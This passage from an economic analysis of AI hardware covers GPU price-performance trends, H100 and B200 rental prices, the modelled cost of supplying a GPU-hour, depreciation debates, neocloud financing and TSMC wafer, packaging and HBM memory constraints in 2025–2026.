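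Epoch AI was wary of the 2.07-year figure in 2022 because it suspected that AI laboratories had started to buy better GPUs, which would make the trend look faster even if hardware wasn't improving any faster. The same objection applies more strongly to the 2026 study, whose average depends directly on what buyers choose. If all buyers moved from Nvidia's chips to Google's next month, the average would jump even though no one had improved a chip. Such a switch should count in a forecast of what AI developers get for their money, but not in a measure of progress in chipmaking.

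The studies also measure speed differently. The 2022 study uses 32-bit arithmetic, the usual standard for graphics and scientific work. AI developers mostly use 16 bits or fewer, and Nvidia's data-centre chips have special circuits for this, called tensor cores. A 32-bit measure misses much of the speed these circuits add. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) has the same weakness. It covers only GPUs used for large models or designed for machine learning, but it still uses 32-bit speeds, and according to its notes, real performance may be higher.

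The choice of arithmetic can change the answer a lot. Epoch AI cites a 2019 study by Bergal, which found that price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 3.0 years for 16-bit. The doubling time fell to 1.8 years when Bergal counted 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step, but Epoch AI doubted that figure because it seemed to rest on nine data points. For the 91 GPUs with known 16-bit speeds in Epoch AI's own data, price-performance doubled every 2.30 years, too close to Epoch AI's 32-bit result to count as a real difference. The choice of arithmetic therefore probably explains part of the gap between 2.46 and 1.7 years, but the 2022 data can't show how much.

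The older trend also covers 15 years and many generations of chips, while the newer one covers only three years, which include Blackwell's arrival. For a ten-year forecast, a doubling time between 1.7 and 2.5 years seems more defensible than either figure alone.

### Where the gain comes from

Chip speed, before accounting for price, has grown steadily. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year. He attributes this growth to higher transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI, with tensor cores and shorter number formats adding further gains. He doesn't say how much each contributed.

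Nvidia's specifications allow a rough split for its two most recent completed changes of generation.

| Chip | Transistors | Peak 16-bit speed (10^15 operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 54 billion | 0.31 |
| H100 | 80 billion | 0.99 |
| B200 | 208 billion | 2.25 |

The H100 has about 1.5 times as many transistors as the A100 on a chip of almost the same size, which is Moore's law in its original sense. But the H100 is 3.2 times as fast, so Nvidia's designers must have made it faster by another factor of about 2.1, through faster tensor cores and higher clock speeds.

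The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, mostly because Nvidia joins two large chips to work as one, doubling the silicon. Each chip has 104 billion transistors, 30% more than an H100 in roughly the same area. At 16 bits, speed rose 2.3-fold, slightly less than the number of transistors, so this time design changes did not increase speed per transistor.

Doubling the silicon in a GPU makes it faster but doesn't by itself make computation cheaper, because the manufacturer has to process twice the area and join the two halves. Fitting more transistors into the same area can lower the cost of computation if the area doesn't become much more expensive to process.

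Shorter number formats give the largest advertised gains. The B200 can work with 4-bit numbers at four times its 16-bit speed. A developer who moves a job from 16-bit arithmetic on an A100 to 4-bit arithmetic on a B200 gets a 29-fold increase in peak speed. Precision accounts for a factor of 4 and everything else for a factor of 7. The 4-bit operations are useful only if the model still works well with such coarse numbers. This source of growth will also run out soon, because chipmakers can halve the length only twice more, to 2 bits and then to 1.

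Epoch AI's adjustment for precision removes most, but perhaps not all, of this effect. By Nvidia's specifications, the GB300 is about 50% faster than the GB200, an earlier Blackwell product, at 4-bit arithmetic and no faster at 16-bit. In Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200. That advantage appears to come from its 4-bit speed, so a developer who trains in 16 bits wouldn't get it.

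### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

The prices that Nvidia's customers pay can't settle this. Epoch AI's figures, combined with Nvidia's peak speeds, imply a price of about $12,000 for an A100 and $37,000 for a GB200, which has the same number of transistors as a B200. Dividing each price by the number of transistors gives:

- A100: about $220 per billion transistors
- H100, at its 2023 price: $375
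- GB200: about $180

The price per transistor rose by about 70% in one generation and then halved in the next. Manufacturing costs almost certainly didn't swing that much, but these prices also include memory and Nvidia's profit, and the H100 went on sale as demand for AI chips took off. The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the A100 but cost 2.5 times as much, so in early 2023 a dollar spent on it bought only 27% more performance. In early 2025, the GB200 offered about 77% more performance per dollar than the H100. Price-performance therefore depends heavily on Nvidia's pricing, and one price rise could cancel out years of engineering progress for buyers.

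Flamm's identity is more useful for the manufacturing cost itself, since it requires only the cost of processing an area of silicon and the number of transistors in that area. The H100 uses a newer manufacturing process than the A100 and fits about 50% more transistors into the same area, so its transistors are cheaper only if processing that area costs less than 50% more. From the H100 to the B200, the break-even increase is 30%.

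Even if the cost of processing hadn't risen at all between the H100 and the B200, the cost per transistor would have fallen by 23% over roughly two years, or 12% a year. That is less than half the rate of almost 30% a year that Flamm's calculation implied when new processes arrived every two years.

The real fall is probably smaller. TSMC, which makes these chips, doesn't publish its prices, so outsiders have to estimate the cost of processing. Wafers generally cost more on newer processes, and chipmakers have stopped moving to larger wafers, a change that used to keep processing costs down. The cost per transistor may be falling slowly or not at all.

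In recent GPU generations, much of the growth in price-performance came from tensor cores, joined chips and changes in Nvidia's prices. These could continue for a while, but Moore's original argument about the cost of components doesn't imply that they will. This weakens the case for treating price-performance growth as a continuation of Moore's law, as people often do, even though the two rates happen to be similar.

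### What renters pay for the same computation

To compare rents across chips, one can divide the rent by the chip's peak speed. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, so an H100 provides about 0.99 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic and a B200 about 2.25. Silicon Data's rents for late November 2026 give:

- H100: $3.08 ÷ 0.99 = $3.11 per petaFLOP/s-hour
- B200: $7.21 ÷ 2.25 = $3.20 per petaFLOP/s-hour

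A year earlier, the same calculation gave $1.98 for the H100 and $2.04 for the B200. A training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation would have cost about $1.4 million on either chip in November 2025 and $2.2 million in November 2026. If rents had fallen as fast as price-performance improved, the H100 would have rented for about $1.35, less than half its actual rent.

The close match between the two chips is consistent with the idea, shared by the Moore's law and scarcity accounts, that renters pay the same price for the same amount of computation. The match is less close in other indexes. The table's Ornn rows use the B200 prices and the premium over the H200 that Tunguz reported. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100.

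| Date | Index | H100 or H200, dollars per petaFLOP/s-hour | B200, dollars per petaFLOP/s-hour | B200 compared with the older chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late November 2025 | Silicon Data | 1.98 | 2.04 | 3% more |
| Early March 2026 | Ornn | 2.05 | 1.03 | 50% less |
| Spring 2026 | SemiAnalysis, composite | 2.85 | 1.64 | 43% less |
| Late April 2026 | Ornn | 3.18 | 2.20 | 31% less |
| November 2026 | Sarı, on-demand | 3.96 | 3.55 | 10% less |
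| Late November 2026 | Silicon Data | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3% more |

In four of the six rows, computation was cheaper on the B200, sometimes much cheaper. A developer who could get B200s in spring 2026 may have paid much less for a training run than one who stayed on H100s. If contract rents have kept SemiAnalysis's H100 figure high, its comparison exaggerates the difference, because its B200 composite excludes contract rents. Ornn's early March figure is also suspiciously low. Still, only Silicon Data's index shows the two chips costing nearly the same per operation, while several other indexes show the rise in rents during 2026.

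The measured change in price also depends on the starting date. SemiAnalysis's composite index implies an H100 price of $6.69 per petaFLOP/s-hour in the second half of 2023. A renter who moved to B200s by spring 2026 paid $1.64, about 76% less. Part of that fall came from the end of the 2023 shortage. The 2026 rise in H100 prices reversed only the most recent part of their decline. In late 2026, Silicon Data's H100 price was about the same as it had been some months before June 2025.

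Peak speed is also only part of what a renter gets. UOB Private Bank's *compute is revenue* gives a rent of $1.62 for an A100 and $2.65 for an H100. Per petaFLOP/s-hour, that is $5.19 for the A100 and $2.68 for the H100. Renters probably wouldn't pay almost double per unit of speed for the older chip if they cared only about 16-bit arithmetic. Both chips have 80 gigabytes of memory, which limits the size of the model they can hold, and some jobs need the memory more than the speed. The B200 has 192 gigabytes, 2.4 times as much as the H100, so Silicon Data's rents are nearly proportional to memory as well as to speed. We can't tell from these rents alone whether renters were paying for speed or memory.

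Switching to a lower-precision number format can reverse the result for some users. In November 2025, 8-bit computation on an H100 cost about $0.99 per petaFLOP/s-hour. A year later, 4-bit computation on a B200 cost about $0.80. A developer whose model could run in the 4-bit format paid 19% less per operation after switching, even though the rent of each chip had risen by 57%. Developers who needed 16-bit arithmetic could not save money this way.

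The B200 improved on the H100 much more for buyers than for renters. UOB Private Bank estimates that an H100 sells for about $37,500 and a B200 for about $35,000, so a dollar spent on a B200 buys 2.4 times as much 16-bit computing power. At the rents the bank lists, however, computing on the B200 is only 10% cheaper, so most of the advantage goes to the owner. If the chips are always rented out, rent covers the price of a B200 in 8.8 months and that of an H100 in 19.4 months. True payback takes longer because these figures exclude servers, power, networking and interest.

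The difference means B200 owners can cut rents a lot if they have to compete for customers. This had started to happen by late 2026, when The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates.

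## What does it cost to supply a GPU-hour?

A provider spends roughly $1.40 to $2.60 to supply an hour on an H100. The figure depends mainly on what the provider paid for the server, how many years it keeps the chip and how many hours it rents out. In late 2026, H100 rents were at or somewhat above the top of this range. B200 rents appear to have been well above cost.

### The formula

The costs that Patel listed can be grouped into hardware (a server, usually with eight GPUs, plus its network and storage), upkeep (repairs and staff), hosting (space and cooling) and electricity. Only the hours that customers rent bring in money, so those hours have to cover the idle ones too:

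cost per rented GPU-hour = (yearly hardware payment + upkeep + hosting) ÷ (number of GPUs × 8,760 × occupancy) + electricity

A year has 8,760 hours. The yearly hardware payment covers the purchase price and interest in equal instalments, like a mortgage, over the years the provider expects to use the machine. For hardware that costs K, an interest rate r and n years of use, the yearly payment is K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

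Feng and Stiller (2026) publish a full set of inputs in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, a study of how AI services bill their customers. They start with an eight-GPU server at $285,000 and add 18% for networking and storage, for a hardware total of $336,300. Spread over five years at 9.33% interest, this comes to about $87,200 a year. Upkeep is 3.5% of the hardware price a year. The server draws 10.2 kW, and hosting costs $150 a month per kilowatt, with a multiplier of 1.1.

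| Item | Calculation | Dollars a year | Per GPU-hour, all hours rented | Per GPU-hour, 70% rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price | $336,300 ÷ 5 | 67,260 | $0.96 | $1.37 |
| Interest | $87,200 − $67,260 | 19,940 | $0.28 | $0.41 |
| Upkeep | 3.5% × $336,300 | 11,770 | $0.17 | $0.24 |
| Hosting | $150 × 12 × 10.2 × 1.1 | 20,200 | $0.29 | $0.41 |
| Total | | 119,170 | $1.70 | $2.43 |

Feng and Stiller round the last figure to $2.40 and count electricity separately, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If the server always drew full power, with the same multiplier of 1.1, electricity would add $0.21 per GPU-hour, bringing the total to $1.91 if every hour is rented and $2.64 if 70% are.

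These inputs are assumptions based on public prices, not any provider's accounts. Patel's $1.40 for an H100, also spread over five years, is about a quarter below the $1.91. A company that buys thousands of servers at a discount and borrows cheaply could plausibly have costs that low.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out electricity. Feng and Stiller chose the occupancy range, and the other ranges are illustrative.

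| Input | Central value | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 70% | 90%: $1.89 | 50%: $3.40 |
| Years of use | 5 | 6: $2.19 | 3: $3.38 |
| Server price | $285,000 | 20% lower: $2.03 | 20% higher: $2.83 |
| Networking and storage | 18% | 10%: $2.29 | 30%: $2.63 |
| Hosting per kW-month | $150 | $100: $2.29 | $200: $2.57 |
| Interest rate | 9.33% | 6%: $2.28 | 12%: $2.55 |
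| Upkeep | 3.5% | 2%: $2.33 | 5%: $2.53 |

Occupancy and years of use matter most because they determine how many hours the provider can spread the hardware's cost over. Providers like long contracts because a customer who commits to every hour for five years removes most of the uncertainty about both. The provider can then profitably accept a rent that would lose money in the on-demand market.

Electricity prices have little effect on the cost of a GPU-hour. Doubling them adds $0.21 an hour, about as much as a 10% rise in the server's price.

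The calculation assumes the server is worthless after five years. If the owner could then sell it for 10% of the original hardware cost, the hourly cost would fall by about $0.11.

### How much of the rent is scarcity profit?

Scarcity profit is the rent minus the full cost of supply, including interest. The table compares the H100 rents from earlier with the modelled cost, including electricity. It assumes that contract customers pay for every hour and that providers rent out 70% of the remaining capacity.

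| H100 rent | Rent | Cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $1.91 | −$0.21 |
| One-year contract, April 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.40 | $1.91 | $0.49 |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $2.64 | $0.10 |
| Standardised price, late November 2026 (Silicon Data) | $3.08 | $2.64 | $0.44 |
| Posted on-demand rent, November 2026 (Sarı) | $3.92 | $2.64 | $1.28 |

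In October 2025, an H100 bought at these prices would have lost money on a one-year contract, so part of the 2026 rise in rents only brought them back up to cost. By late November, scarcity profit was about 14% of the rent in Silicon Data's index. A provider with Patel's costs earned a much larger share, 42% of the April contract rent, or $1.00.

At the cheap end of the market, H100s rented for slightly less than the modelled cost of supplying them, even assuming every hour was rented. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a price of $1.87 per H100-hour, the rate on Vast.ai, a marketplace for GPU rentals. Some of the hosts there may have bought their machines second-hand, or may accept any rent above their running costs.

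Scarcity profit on Blackwell chips was probably larger. If a B200 server costs twice as much as Feng and Stiller's server and draws 50% more power, an hour costs about $4.97 at 70% occupancy. These assumptions are cautious, since UOB Private Bank estimates that the chip itself costs slightly less than an H100. Silicon Data's index put the rent at $7.21, so almost a third of it would be scarcity profit. The same server would have lost money at the $3.68 rent that SemiAnalysis reported in April.

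### Who keeps the profit

The cost of supplying a GPU-hour includes a large profit for Nvidia, because its margin is part of the server's price. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, so it spent about $25 to make and deliver each $100 of products it sold. The margin was 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% in the same quarter a year earlier.

This gives a rough split of the $3.08 rent, if we take Epoch AI's figure of $26,000 for an H100 in 2025 and assume that Nvidia earns its average margin on that chip.

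| Where $3.08 goes | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Making the chip (foundry, memory makers and other suppliers) | 0.28 |
| Nvidia's gross profit on the chip | 0.82 |
| Rest of the server, networking and storage | 0.68 |
| Upkeep | 0.24 |
| Hosting | 0.41 |
| Electricity | 0.21 |
| Provider's scarcity profit | 0.44 |

The hardware amounts in the top three rows include a total of $0.41 in interest, which goes to lenders. Nvidia gets almost twice as much from each GPU-hour as the provider keeps in scarcity profit, and three times as much as the companies that make the chip. The suppliers' $0.28 also includes their profits.

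When rents rise, however, the extra money goes first to the chips' owners. B200 rents rose 57% over the year to November 2026, while Nvidia's gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points. Nvidia gained mostly by selling more, with revenue up 103% to $115.8 billion. It may have raised prices in line with its costs, which would have left its margin unchanged, but it does not seem to have captured much of the owners' extra income.

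Nvidia's suppliers may now be getting a larger share of its revenue. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of the company's filing, lists a forecast gross margin of 71–72% on revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter. Production costs would be roughly $4 billion higher than at a margin of 74.8%. Rising memory prices are one plausible cause.

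Nvidia also shares in rents directly. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes an arrangement in which Nvidia guarantees smaller cloud companies' borrowing in return for part of their future revenue.

Many neoclouds report losses despite the shortage. In the second quarter of 2026, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius had earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of 40–60% of revenue, but depreciation was about 50% of revenue and interest another 20%, according to 中财网's *Neocloud高杠杆扩张期 靠长协与GPU抵押续命* (2026). These shares are close to those in the worked example, where the hardware price is 56% of the cost before electricity and interest is 17%. The 2026 rise in rents has not shown up as profit, likely because customers on old contracts still pay lower rents and because a company that doubles its fleet pays for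 many chips before they bring in revenue.

### How far margins could shrink

The cost of a new chip determines whether suppliers add capacity, but they keep running existing chips at much lower rents because they have already paid for them. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, almost all of it for data-centre space, and uses the same figure for the H100. Feng and Stiller put hosting, upkeep and electricity for an H100 at $0.67 an hour if every hour is rented. At that cost, H100 rents could fall by about three quarters from $2.74 an hour before owners had reason to switch the chips off.

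Owners might keep their GPUs even longer. A provider with a ten-year lease on a building owes the rent whether or not the racks run, so electricity and repairs are the only costs that matter when it decides whether to keep them running. Some owners also can't easily sell their GPUs. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the credit agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale exclude GPU servers from the usual permissions to dispose of equipment.

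New supply is more fragile, though Nvidia has a lot of room to protect it by cutting prices. Its operating income was $77.5 billion in the October quarter, or 67% of revenue, so it could cut prices by two thirds and still cover its production and operating costs at the same volume. That would reduce the modelled cost of an H100 from $2.64 to about $1.90 an hour. Suppliers could also give up some profit, and providers could bargain for cheaper hosting.

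A fall in rents to $2 an hour would therefore not necessarily stop investment. Cloud companies and Nvidia would first dispute who takes the loss. Nvidia has no reason to cut prices while it sells everything it can make, so the shortage accounts for part of the cost of supply, and that cost would probably fall once the shortage ended.

### How long does a GPU stay useful?

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the price in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip, which is called depreciation. The simplest method, straight-line, charges the same amount each year. A $40,000 chip costs $6,667 a year over six years and $13,333 a year over three, so assuming a longer life raises the profits the company reports now.

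Short seller Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big technology companies were inflating their earnings by assuming too long a life for AI chips (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Friedman, in *How GPUs Became the Newest Financial Asset*, puts the possible adjustment to earnings at $176 billion through 2028.

Companies also disagree on how many years of useful life to assume for their hardware. Friedman notes that Amazon shortened its assumption from six years to five in February 2025, while Meta lengthened its own in the same period. CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. Analysts at SiliconANGLE (2025) expected AI-focused clouds to settle on five.

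The chips rarely wear out that fast. A widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year comes from a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, uses the 9% to argue that a cluster is worth little without the engineers who keep it running. But Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions to the job, many of which a restart would fix, rather than dead cards. One supercomputing centre that tracked replacements replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 figure is imprecise because it represents only two cards, but it is hard to reconcile with a rate near 9%. Google kept its P100s in service for nine years.

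The real dispute is about how quickly a chip's income falls. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), which extends an argument its author first made about Bitcoin miners in 2022, compares AI chips with the miners' machines. Those machines' remaining earnings fell much faster than their book value, which the miners depreciated in a straight line. The comparison is imperfect because miners compete for a fixed number of new coins, so each new machine reduces the output of all the old ones. A new B200 doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic an H100 can do, so the H100's rent falls only if the new chips push down the market price.

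The H100's rental price rose in 2026. 정 reports that it rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn's index on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier. That was about 70% of the H200's rent and half of the B200's. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described the company's hardware as a durable, productive asset in high demand among renters. According to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, older chips have remained valuable partly because anyone can download open-weight AI models and run them on rented hardware.

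*Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026), from the venture firm a16z, makes the most direct comparison. It uses Ornn's data to plot each chip's rent against a line for straight-line depreciation over six years. In October 2026, every model rented for between 9% and 143% above its line. Sternstein concedes that the A100 and H100 spent more time below their lines than above them. a16z's crypto arm has invested in Ornn, so the firm is not neutral.

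Staying above that line is also only weak evidence that the accounts value the chip correctly. A chip's value is the sum of the rents it will still earn. If rents fell in a straight line to zero over six years, only a quarter of the total would remain after three years, but the chip would still be on the books at half its purchase price. For straight-line depreciation to match the chip's real value with interest at 9.33%, its rent after running costs could fall by only about 36% over the six years, and by 18% over the first three.

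H100 contract rents come fairly close to this path, but only because of the 2026 rise. After subtracting running costs of $0.40 an hour, the one-year contract rent was 51% below its early 2023 level in October 2025 and 25% below it in April 2026. The A100 did worse. Zeoli notes that Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020 and that it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. Part of that 61–75% fall comes from comparing Amazon's list price with cheaper providers' prices.

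Early buyers still did very well. Zeoli follows an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70% of the time at market rates.

| Year | Cash earned after running costs | Straight-line depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $6,667 |
| 2 | $17,800 | $6,667 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $6,667 |
| 4 to 6, each | about $12,000 | $6,667 |

The chip paid for itself in about 17 months, before interest, and earned half of its six-year total in the first two years. Zeoli concludes that six years is a reasonable life but that companies should record more of the cost early on. While fleets grow by 50% a year, most chips are young, and straight-line depreciation equals 31% of the fleet's cash earnings, compared with 40% if growth stopped. Straight-line depreciation therefore makes fast-growing companies look more profitable than they are, as Burry argued,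 although the evidence on how long chips last contradicts him if he means that they become worthless after three years.

Resale prices also suggest that GPUs lose value quickly early on. Friedman lists new H100s at $25,000–40,000 and those more than two years old at $7,000–12,000, less than a third of the price. He collected these prices when rents were falling, so the same chips may sell for more after rents rose in 2026.

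The cost of supplying a GPU-hour also depends on how long the chip earns money. If an H100 is used for three years and then has no resale value, an hour costs $3.59 including electricity, so renting it out at the late-November price of $3.08 would lose money. The claim that 2026 H100 rents included scarcity profit therefore depends on the chips earning money into their fourth and fifth years.

### What lenders charge

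Lenders were still willing to take a risk on those later years in August 2026, when CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan secured by its GPUs. According to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the loan runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three. Repayment in the last two years therefore depends on the rent CoreWeave can get then.

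Credit became harder to get in the autumn. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates just as investors were growing more sceptical, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that in October Nebius borrowed from Citi for only 364 days while the market for riskier bonds was on hold ahead of the American midterm elections.

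By November, banks and loan investors were tightening terms for AI infrastructure even where a hyperscaler guaranteed repayment, according to a Reuters report relayed by the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion in *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026). The article describes higher interest margins, stricter tests of cash flow and neocloud bond sales that the borrowers shelved. Elon Musk made a stronger claim in a post quoted in Feeley's *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026), writing that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centres. Musk's SpaceX competes with those companies for customers and had just raised a huge sum itself.

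Large borrowers could still get financing. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal in which another company buys the chips and SpaceX pays quarterly to use them for five years. Nvidia has also reached agreements in principle with six financial firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion over time, according to *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (Makhana Mornings, 2026).

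Higher interest rates alone add little to the cost of a GPU-hour. In the worked example, each extra percentage point adds about $0.05, so a neocloud that pays three points more needs about $0.14 more an hour, or 6%.

A shorter loan is a bigger problem, because repaying the lender in three years instead of five raises the yearly payment on the server from $87,200 to $133,600. The provider then needs $3.59 an hour to pay its bills, including electricity, during those three years, even if the chip keeps earning money for two more. Completed H100 rentals brought $2.74 an hour in October. At that price, the provider would run out of cash even though the server would be profitable over its whole life. Unless it finds a customer who pays in advance, a guarantor such as Nvidia, or shareholders willing to cover the gap, it doesn't buy the server, and the chips go to a hyperscaler or another borrower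 with better credit.

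## How far do wafers, packaging and memory limit the supply of chips?

The supply of GPUs limits how many a neocloud can buy, however much it can borrow. Production has grown fast, but buyers wanted even more. By the end of 2026 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI processors, should have about nine times as much capacity for packaging them as it had three years earlier. Packaging was the main bottleneck at first, then memory, and by early 2026 the silicon wafers on which TSMC makes the processors. None of the three was plentiful in autumn 2026.

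### From wafer to server

An AI processor begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints dozens of processors on each one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced processes, labelled 5nm, 3nm and 2nm from oldest to newest, at about 90%. Hopper and Blackwell chips use the 5nm family, and Rubin uses 3nm.

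Testing the finished wafer and cutting it into pieces, or dies, takes one to four weeks. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, then places the processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin silicon base with very fine wiring. Packaging, final assembly and the last tests take about eight weeks. Contract manufacturers then build the GPUs into servers, along with CPUs, network cards and a lot of ordinary memory.

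| Step | Suppliers | Capacity | Planned additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | About 190,000 5nm and 130,000 3nm wafers a month at TSMC in late 2025 | Four new 3nm factories in 2027–2028; 2nm capacity to more than double in 2027 |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $11.2 billion of sales in the last quarter of 2025 | New lines, some of which customers have offered to finance |
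| Packaging | TSMC, with some work at ASE, Amkor and Intel | More than 130,000 wafers a month at TSMC by the end of 2026 | At least 200,000 a month in 2027 |

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity in wafers. Epoch AI works out the processor figures from TSMC's revenue, and the packaging figures come from equipment suppliers, as reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

Packaging is the quickest step to expand. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for equipment at seven to nine months or more. A wafer factory takes longer because the owner has to finish a cleanroom, the dust-free space for the machines, before installing them. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra 3nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, that should start production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*. Three others should also start production,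 one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028.

Those factories use a process that TSMC already runs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new process takes five to seven years to develop, build capacity for and bring to high volume.

Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space, according to the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI reports that big customers have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the machines in them. It expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

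### How many GPUs can the factories make?

A GPU needs all three inputs, so its production can't exceed the smallest of these:

- processor wafers × GPUs' worth of good dies per wafer
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per GPU

Yield is the share of pieces that work. Suppose the whole 2025 supply of each input had gone into B300s, each with two processor dies of about 800 mm² and eight stacks of memory.

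About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced dies at 50–85%. If 70% of dies work and 5% of packages then fail, one wafer supplies enough dies for 20 GPUs. The dies and memory stacks in each package cover almost 2,600 mm². Allowing for gaps between them, roughly 16 packages fit on a packaging wafer, and about 15 of those work.

Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make. If memory accounts for two thirds of that, the chip's 141 gigabytes of memory cost about $16 each. At that price, the 288 gigabytes in a B300 would cost about $4,600.

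| Input | Supply in 2025 | B300s it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 5nm wafers (TSMC) | 2.2 million | 43 million |
| Packaging wafers (TSMC) | 645,000 | 10 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | 7 million |

If every chip sold in 2025 had been a B300, memory would have limited supply the most, followed closely by packaging. TSMC made enough 5nm wafers for six times as many GPUs, though phone and computer makers also wanted those wafers. Many of the chips actually sold had less memory than a B300, so the real limits were higher.

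The same arithmetic gives a rough number for Nvidia in 2026. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia secured about 650,000 packaging wafers for the year, around half of the total. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reports a higher packaging yield than the 95% assumed above. So Nvidia could package

650,000 × 16 × 0.98 ≈ 10.2 million GPUs the size of a B300.

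At about $37,000 each, the price of a GB200 chip, these GPUs would sell for about $377 billion. That is plausible for Nvidia, whose revenue reached $115.8 billion in the October quarter, although that figure also includes networking equipment and other chips. At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could package about 24 million such GPUs a year for all its customers.

The wafer limit is much harder to estimate for Rubin. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of the 437,000 3nm wafers they were due to get in 2026, TSMC could make about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs. That is only 6.4 GPUs per wafer, compared with about 20 expected from geometry and a 70% yield. The CPUs and network chips in a Rubin system also need 3nm wafers, which may explain some of the gap, and a new design may start with a poor yield, but these two factors probably don't explain all of it.

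Whether wafers or packaging is scarcer depends on how many GPUs each wafer yields. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, all the 3nm wafers that TSMC was making in late 2025 would be enough for about 10 million Rubins a year, far fewer than it could package by the end of 2026. At 20 per wafer, they would be enough for 32 million, and packaging would be the tighter limit.

### Why memory ran short

HBM consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The same factories make HBM and ordinary DRAM. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and HBM4, the version in Rubin, uses nearly four times as much. If one wafer of ordinary DRAM holds one unit of memory, a factory that moves 12 of its 100 wafers to HBM loses 12 units of ordinary DRAM and gains only three or four units of HBM.

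Their figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. If each bit of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of other DRAM, HBM would need 22–28% of all DRAM wafers.

Newer GPUs need more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A B300 or Rubin has 3.6 times as much as an H100. Although a B300 is faster than an H100, it offers about 37% less 16-bit speed per gigabyte of memory, so when memory limits production, making B300s instead of H100s yields less total computing power. Demand for HBM in 2026 is about 4.3 billion gigabytes, enough for 15 million GPUs with 288 gigabytes each. TSMC's packaging lines could handle around 20 million GPUs that year.

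Export rules changed which companies got high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before US restrictions closed that market. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon then took about 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of these four companies' spending on chip components over the two years.

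HBM used to earn memory makers higher margins than ordinary DRAM, which gave them a good reason to favour it. By early 2026, ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that its margins were as high or higher. Chiam and colleagues expect that buyers will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to persuade memory makers to produce it, which would leave even less ordinary memory for everyone else.

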